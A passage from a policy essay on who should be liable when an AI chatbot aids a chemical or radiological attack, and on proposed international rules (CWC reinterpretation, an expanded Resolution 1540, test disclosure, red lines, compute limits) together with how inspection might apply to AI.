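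The number of contributors also weakens criminal cases. One employee may know that the filter is weak, another that users have complained, and a third that an alert is waiting, without any of them knowing about the man. This is less of a problem in civil law because, under the EU directive, victims can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others. The law on responsibility between states is less certain, but the International Court of Justice accepted in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies even when many states have contributed to the harm.

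Perhaps nobody was legally obliged to warn the police. American law imposes no general duty to report another person's planned crime. OpenAI's policy is to notify police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", as CNA reports, but this policy is voluntary. Britain and the EU have stricter rules. In Britain, a person can commit a crime by withholding information they know or believe might help prevent terrorism. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, although it is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Both rules apply only if someone is aware of the danger, and nobody at the Irish company had read the alert. Such rules give companies some reason not to check for signs of danger.

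### Who should answer

OpenAI's defence in Florida reflects the view that responsibility lies chiefly with the user, who formed the plan and carried it out. The law does not usually blame a library for what a reader does with a book. This view is hard to fault as an account of who deserves prison, but it does not adequately protect the public, because punishment comes only after an attack and is sometimes impossible. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, died by suicide. Imprisoning the man in Britain would not pay for the care of the 27 people injured, and he is unlikely to have the money himself.

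Others would put more of the burden on the developer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a hosted chatbot, that is often the developer, which can test a model once and improve its safeguards for every user. The main objection is that a developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse many legitimate chemists, while the man could still turn to an open-weight model whose publisher no court can reach. Limiting liability to negligence partly answers this objection, since a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing. But judges would have to decide case by case, after people have been hurt, which precautions against chemical misuse are reasonable.

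The remaining position is that states should be held responsible, because only they are parties to the weapons treaties and can impose duties on every company in their territory. That responsibility would be hard to enforce. France would have to accuse a close ally, prove a breach of a vague duty and find a court with jurisdiction, and even a judgment in its favour might not compensate the victims.

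The case for suing the developer is strongest when it runs the model itself, because it can still change the safeguards and close accounts after release. In the invented case, the Irish company has some of that control and should share the liability. Once a company has published a model's weights, it has little control left, and suing it does less to prevent the next attack. Governments can still control the chemicals, the radioactive sources and the laboratories, so the case for state responsibility is stronger for open-weight models, even though state responsibility is the hardest kind for courts to enforce.

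## Proposals for multilateral rules

Courts and governments could judge a developer's precautions more easily if states had agreed on what those precautions should be. Proposals for an agreement range from a new interpretation of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) to a world agency with power over AI research. Some are detailed, while others are only a paragraph long. Few have a government's support. They also vary widely in how they cover chatbot answers, in-house testing, specialised chemistry models and automated laboratories.

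### A shared reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC's members could agree on what the treaty already means, which would require less new law than the other options. They could declare that its ban on assisting anyone "in any way" covers help that a person or company knowingly gives through an AI system. They could also agree that each government should set rules for AI developers and automated laboratories on its territory, and give the OPCW a permanent channel to those companies. No government appears to have drafted such a text. The obvious occasion to adopt one is the Sixth Review Conference in 2028, where Britain already hopes for reform.

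States have clarified the treaty this way before. In December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties adopted an understanding that law enforcement, which the treaty permits as a purpose, does not include spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and did not change the treaty's text. In a 2017 decision on the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors, the Executive Council asked the Director-General to keep it informed. As of last March, the OPCW was still sending the Council a yearly note on its work against terrorism (OPCW, 2026). A decision on AI could set up a similar report on what each government requires of developers.

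The OPCW's working group on AI has described measures that could go into such a decision. Its report adapts three from proposals for biological design software and applies them to companies that supply tools for planning chemical synthesis. These companies could verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their reasons for wanting advanced functions. They could also screen requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and run "red-flag" tests before releasing a model to find out whether it would give significant help with a serious attack. For automated laboratories, the group points to login controls, records of users' activity, and checks on the jobs they submit. The group presents these measures as good practice that the OPCW might encourage, but the Conference could ask every government to require them.

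A shared interpretation would guide governments, but it would apply to companies only where governments wrote it into national law. Nobody would inspect the companies. Governments would report on their laws, which are usually public, so the reports would not expose dangerous test results. The channel to developers would need more protection if companies used it to discuss what their models can do. The OPCW has strict confidentiality rules, but states wrote them mainly for information from governments and inspections.

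The declaration about assistance would probably have less effect than the request for national rules, because developers rarely knowingly help a weapon maker. In-house testing would also not be covered unless governments chose to regulate it.

The main objection is that the CWC's members can no longer agree on much. Digital Journal's *‘Regret’ as toxic arms watchdog fails to agree roadmap* attributes the failure of the 2023 Review Conference to deep divisions between Western powers on one side and Russia and Syria on the other. But Syria's new government now cooperates with the OPCW, and Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero notes that the Executive Council unanimously supported the revised 2027 budget and a decision on analysing biological toxins. The Conference can also decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if it cannot reach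 consensus.

However, a new reading of the treaty would have less legal force if it were adopted by a divided vote. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement between the parties helps to settle what a treaty means. If Russia or China voted against the new reading, it could say it had never agreed.

### What campaign groups have asked for

The CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations, has twice raised AI with the treaty's members. In *NGO Statement*, Roul and Kiyaei (2024) asked the annual Conference to have the OPCW use AI to detect misuse of chemicals, promote research on AI and share the findings, and set transparency standards for AI systems with military uses. They also asked the OPCW's members to write international norms defining the permissible uses of AI in industries that work with chemicals.

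The brief request for norms comes closest to a rule for developers. Roul and Kiyaei wanted the norms to emphasise safety, transparency and ethics, but did not propose specific uses to forbid or tests for companies to run. Norms on "uses" would apply more naturally to a chemical company that buys an AI tool than to the developer that sells it.

In 2025, Kiyaei and Roul made six requests. They repeated the call for norms and asked states to prioritize them, drawing on the OPCW's recent conferences and working group. The new requests were for civil society to take part in all the OPCW's work on AI and to receive funding and training for it. The demand on military systems became milder. In 2024 it was for the OPCW to establish standards, and in 2025 it was for states to "support transparency measures".

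Neither statement asks governments to make AI companies share their test results. The Coalition has good reason to care about access, since campaign groups can address the Conference but cannot vote in it. After the 2023 Review Conference, states spent a year discussing the role of civil society. According to the OPCW, those talks ended in 2024 with recommendations that included better accreditation of such groups. Still, better access will do little for them on AI until someone proposes a draft rule.

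### A wider Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council could act with fewer votes and bind more states. It could add radiological weapons to Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and extend the controls the resolution requires of every state to cover AI systems. No Council member appears to have proposed such a resolution.

Any duty on AI would need to be specific, because a duty to "control AI" would be too vague to enforce. States could be required to make large developers test their models for weapons knowledge, and to make cloud laboratories and sellers of synthesis software check their customers. The Committee could then check whether states had done so. The Council took a small step in this direction in Resolution 2325 of 2016, when it recognised a need to control access to information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction, but it did not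 spell out what states should do about software that produces such information.

A new resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. It would bind all UN members immediately, without ratification. The Committee would still check only written laws, so dangerous test results could stay with the companies and their national regulators. The resolution could cover all four AI activities if its drafters named them, but only where they help non-state actors. Governments' own chemical weapons programmes would still fall under the CWC, and no particular body would be responsible for their radiological weapons programmes.

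Some governments complained in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the whole world, and they would do so again. The usual reply is that nearly every state has since reported to the Committee and so accepted the arrangement in practice. A Russian veto is the more serious obstacle, because Russia has firmly objected to bringing digital subjects into the Committee's work. The part on radiological weapons might have a better chance as a separate proposal. The nuclear terrorism convention, which Russia proposed in the 1990s, already covers radioactive material, so Russian diplomats would find it awkward to oppose the same idea in the Council.

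The resolution's 2027 review gives states a date to work towards.

### A treaty on radiological weapons

The treaty that the UN General Assembly asked for in 2023 would ban only the use of radiological weapons by states, so it would do little about AI. To do more, it would need to ban developing the weapons and assisting anyone who does, and require governments to apply both bans to private persons through criminal law, as the CWC already does for chemical weapons.

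Even a full ban would give developers few new duties, since the nuclear terrorism convention already covers knowingly helping and the new treaty would not require them to test their models. But a government that used AI to design a radiological weapon would be breaking a specific ban, and AI companies would have an agreed definition to test against instead of writing their own.

A treaty on radiological weapons would be difficult to verify because the material for these weapons is found in ordinary hospitals and factories. States could do without inspectors, as they have in the treaty on biological weapons, or ask the IAEA to review national registers of radioactive sources. Either way, the radiological weapons treaty would not by itself give anyone access to a company's test results, so its secrecy rules would mostly need to cover the registers.

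The objection to this proposal is that it has to begin in the Conference on Disarmament, where a single member can block it. Supporters can answer that states have bypassed the Conference before. When India blocked the nuclear test ban there in 1996, Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But that treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, still have not. A radiological treaty that took effect after any 40 or 50 ratifications would avoid this problem, although it would bind only the states that joined.

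### Giving test results to outside experts

Sofi is more concerned with companies' private testing. He wants a law requiring AI developers to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. He also calls for formal, lasting channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW, and for rules that cover the whole industry, not only the companies that currently care about safety.

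The proposal is only sketched in a short article, which leaves the hardest choices open. Sofi does not name the body that would receive the results. The OPCW would suit chemical weapons but has no expertise in radioactive material, for which the IAEA would be better. He also does not say what the experts could do about an alarming result. If they could only write to the company, they would have little more power than the outside testers companies now invite in.

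A duty to disclose evaluations also has a loophole, because a developer that ran no chemical tests would have nothing to submit. The rule would therefore need to require developers to run the tests, which would take some agreement on how to run them. The reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up in 2025 would be a reasonable start.

Giving the OPCW a legal right to the results would probably take a full amendment to the CWC, which a single state can block. A few governments could instead impose the duty through matching national laws and let their regulators share the results with the OPCW. Laws in the United States and China would cover most of the leading general-purpose models but not automated laboratories. They would also miss many chemistry models unless legislators included the university groups and drug companies that build them.

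The strongest argument against the idea is that it would put every developer's weak points in one place, where a spy or a thief could find them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review a proposal by Stein and others that would reduce this danger by dividing the work. Private auditors would run routine tests, questioning a model as an ordinary user would. Public bodies with security-cleared staff would handle the critical risks, with access to the model's inner workings. An expert body could also read the most sensitive answers at the company's offices and take away only the scores and the method.

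### Red lines

Some campaigners would start with a short list of things that no AI system may do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed in September 2025 by more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The possible red lines its organisers suggest include a ban on deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

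A political agreement of this kind would not need ratification, but it would not be legally binding until states turned it into a treaty or national rules. Its simplicity would help in public debate but make it hard to apply, because governments would still have to define how much help is too much.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues suggests how a precise line might work. If the line were "material uplift" as they defined it, the model they tested would have crossed it for radiological weapons, but only narrowly. A small change in the definition would have put the model below the line, so companies would have strong reason to argue about the definition.

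### A conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues work mostly at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival. They reviewed international agreements proposed since 2023 and then wrote their own proposal. Their aims include reducing the danger from chemical and radiological weapons, but they are at least as worried about people losing control of AI.

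The proposed treaty would require close supervision of any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise this threshold. They would examine each model at intervals during its development, as well as before release. If they found an unacceptable risk, including a risk of malicious use, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause work. Otherwise the work could continue, which makes the treaty conditional. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and companies that rent out computing power would have to know their customers and report how much those customers use.

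The treaty would ideally cover military models, which most AI laws leave out, as well as civilian ones. It would bind the states that ratified it, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that it cannot work without the United States and China. American ratification would normally require the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and the president opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI.

Researchers disagree widely about where to put the threshold. Of the proposals in the review, Miotti and Wasil's has the lowest, at 10^21 operations, and PauseAI's has the highest, at 10^25. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest and equals the European Union's figure. No threshold in that range is quite right for chemical weapons, because the software in the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment would probably have fallen below even the lowest. The treaty would also not cover automated laboratories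 unless a large model controls them.

Proposals also differ on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous or shown to be safe. Righetti points out that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would clearly justify intervention, such as a controlled trial of what beginners can do with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence of safety, as other dangerous industries must, though they admit that nobody can yet supply the ideal kind of evidence. There have been so few trials in chemistry that whichever side had to prove its case, the government or the company, would usually lose.

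Critics such as Klein and Patrick think that great-power rivalry and slow ratification rule out a treaty like this for now. They would build on voluntary agreements among smaller groups of states. Scholefield and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that governments begin at home with security audits, customer checks and a duty to report harm caused by AI, partly because people may support stricter rules only after they see concrete harm.

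A framework convention would be a compromise between the two. States first agree on broad aims and a forum, then add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. Maas and Villalobos, who favour this approach, recommend listing the likely protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them. One protocol could cover chemical and radiological misuse, which might let states agree on how to test AI for weapons risks without first settling their broader disagreements about AI.

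### An oversight body for chemical AI

In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, a review of AI in their field, the chemists Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should concentrate on a narrow class of "advanced chemical models" and avoid creating paperwork for low-risk research. This class could include, for example, models trained on particularly sensitive chemical data that is not widely available.

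An independent International Artificial Intelligence Oversight organisation would supervise AI development more generally. Its members would include AI researchers, policymakers, ethicists and security experts. It could require approval before high-risk research begins, much as ethics boards do for medical experiments. Participating countries would pass laws allowing international trade only in AI products the organisation had certified. Developers would have to publish their red-teaming results, and outside auditors would examine the highest-stakes systems.

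This is the only one of the larger schemes that starts from chemistry, and it could cover the specialised models that computing thresholds miss. But its suggested test, whether a model was trained on sensitive data, may be the wrong one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' program, the best-known case of a chemistry model designing nerve agents, learned largely from public data about drug-like molecules, so the test would not have caught it. A rule based on what a model can do would have had a better chance.

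The duty to publish red-team results could also help attackers. A regulator could reduce that risk by keeping the method secret and publishing only that testers found a fault and whether the company fixed it.

### Limits on computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls on hardware rather than on the knowledge in models. It cites the CWC, the OPCW, and the nuclear and export control regimes among its inspirations. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a set of measures that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed size. Chips would have built-in limits, a global registry would record their owners, and states would restrict their production and export.

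The scheme would bind chipmakers, data centres and developers through national laws under an international regime. It would need few rules about hazardous information, because inspectors would examine chips and records of their use, not models' answers about nerve agents. But it is designed to stop very large models and does not address chemical risks from models below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

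### The proposals side by side

In the table, "missed" activities are those that a proposal would leave without a clear rule even if states adopted it in full.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Main duty | Who would check | Protection of hazardous results | Vote or ratification | Activities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reading of the CWC | States, with limited legal force; companies through national law | To avoid knowing help through AI and set national rules | Nobody on site; states report | Little needed for reports on laws | Consensus, or two thirds of those voting | In-house testing, unless national rules add it |
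| Wider Resolution 1540 | All UN members | To stop AI help to private weapon makers | The 1540 Committee, on paper | Little needed for reports on laws | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | None, if the text names all four |
| Radiological weapons treaty | States that join; people through criminal law | To avoid developing, using or assisting | Undecided | Undecided | Consensus in Geneva or a vote elsewhere, then ratification | In-house testing; answers given unknowingly |
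| Disclosure of weapons tests | AI developers | To submit results to experts | The expert body | Confidential submission | National laws, or a CWC amendment | Automated laboratories; many chemistry models |
| AI red lines | States, politically | To forbid systems that facilitate weapons | Undecided | Undecided | Agreement between governments | Depends on the definition |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | States that join; developers through national law | To allow audits and pause if the risk is too high | AI safety institutes and private auditors | Public bodies run the most sensitive tests | Ratification, including by the United States and China | Small chemistry models; automated laboratories |
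| Oversight body for chemical AI | States that take part; developers through national law | To get approval and certification | The new body and outside auditors | Weak, since developers publish results | New agreement and national laws | Most automated laboratories |
| Compute Pause Button | Chipmakers, data centres and developers | To stay below a limit on training | Auditors of chips and data centres | Little needed | New regime and national laws | All four, for models below the limit |

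### What an inspector would count

Several of these proposals assume that something like the OPCW could work for AI, but OPCW inspectors check things they can see and measure. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes how they verify the destruction of declared stockpiles and visit military and industrial sites around the world. An AI model would be harder to inspect this way because it is not a physical object and its owner can copy it in minutes.

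Verifying destruction is the part of the OPCW's work that is hardest to apply to AI. Inspectors can confirm that a shell has been destroyed by watching it go through a furnace, but they could not tell from watching a company delete a dangerous model whether someone had kept a copy on another machine.

Chips are the part of AI most like chemicals, because they are physical, they come from a small number of factories, and inspectors can find and count them. Many proposals therefore rely on computing power. But inspectors can infer less about the intended use of chips than of some chemicals. Certain precursors have few uses other than making a nerve agent, so an unexplained tonne of one is suspicious in itself. A building full of chips could just as easily be used for a translation or advertising model as for a chemistry model.

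Inspectors could instead test the model, as the OPCW's laboratories test a chemical sample. Every competent laboratory should get the same result from a sample, but Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can significantly change how a model performs. They also quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Test results for a model are harder to check independently, too. The OPCW can divide a sample and send it to laboratories in different countries, but an AI safety institute may get full access only to models from its own country. Other governments would then have to trust its results or rely on a shallower test.

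An inspector could check a company's behavior more easily than its model's knowledge. The IAEA sends teams to nuclear plants to read procedures, interview staff and judge whether people there take safety seriously. A similar team at an AI company could check whether the company had run the tests it promised, limited access to the results to a few people, and followed up on its alerts. The team could also count the flagged conversations about toxic chemicals that no employee had read. That count would show whether the company was reviewing such conversations, but not what the model knows.

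Declarations would also transfer fairly well to AI. CWC members declare their relevant chemicals and facilities to the OPCW, whose inspectors look for discrepancies. Developers could declare their largest models, the tests they had run for weapons-related capabilities, and the results. Inspectors could not confirm every entry, but an employee or a later test could expose a company that had signed a false declaration.

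Some proposals add challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues mention the OPCW's power to carry them out as a comparison for AI, but the reluctance of the CWC's members to use that power makes it a weak precedent.

Many researchers object to nuclear-style institutions for AI in general. Hatz lists their reasons: AI is a general technology used throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly. Most of these reasons also apply to an OPCW for AI. She replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, because we learn something by finding out why a successful policy would fail for AI.

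On that approach, the OPCW is a good model for automated laboratories but a poor one for chatbots. An inspector can compare a laboratory's equipment, chemical stocks and orders. The OPCW working group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use computer platforms, so inspectors would need access to digital records as well as storerooms. That would change their work considerably, but they would still be tracing chemicals.

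### Published models and absent states

Open-weight models pose a problem for almost every proposal, because no later rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A treaty that took effect in 2030, for example, would not remove copies downloaded in 2026. Supporters can reply that the rules would still apply to new models before release, when testing and a pause are possible. This is a good answer for large models from companies in member states, but not for small chemistry programs that a university group can train and post online by itself.

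Once a model is in circulation, states would have to regulate something other than the model itself. An expanded Resolution 1540 could require customer checks at cloud laboratories and tighter control of radioactive sources. Both measures would hinder an attacker regardless of which model he used. Customer checks at companies that rent out computing power would catch some people who run altered models on rented machines, but nobody who runs a small altered model at home.

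The other general objection is that AI companies could move to countries that refuse to join. Trager and others, whose scheme resembles that of Alampara and colleagues, would have member states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include some means of enforcement. The CWC has similarly barred its members since 2000 from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

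Such a club can also look unfair. Hatz describes the concern that arrangements run by a few advanced states divide the world into states that have the technology and states that must ask for it. Many governments make the same complaint about the nuclear treaties. O'Keefe tries to address this concern in his "Chips for Peace" plan, under which members would share the benefits of AI widely, regulate their own developers and withhold advanced chips only from states that stay out.

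Trade pressure works when a country cannot easily get the restricted goods elsewhere. States that stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention lost suppliers of chemicals their factories needed. An AI treaty might cut non-members off from the best chips and the newest commercial models, but their citizens could still download any published open-weight model.
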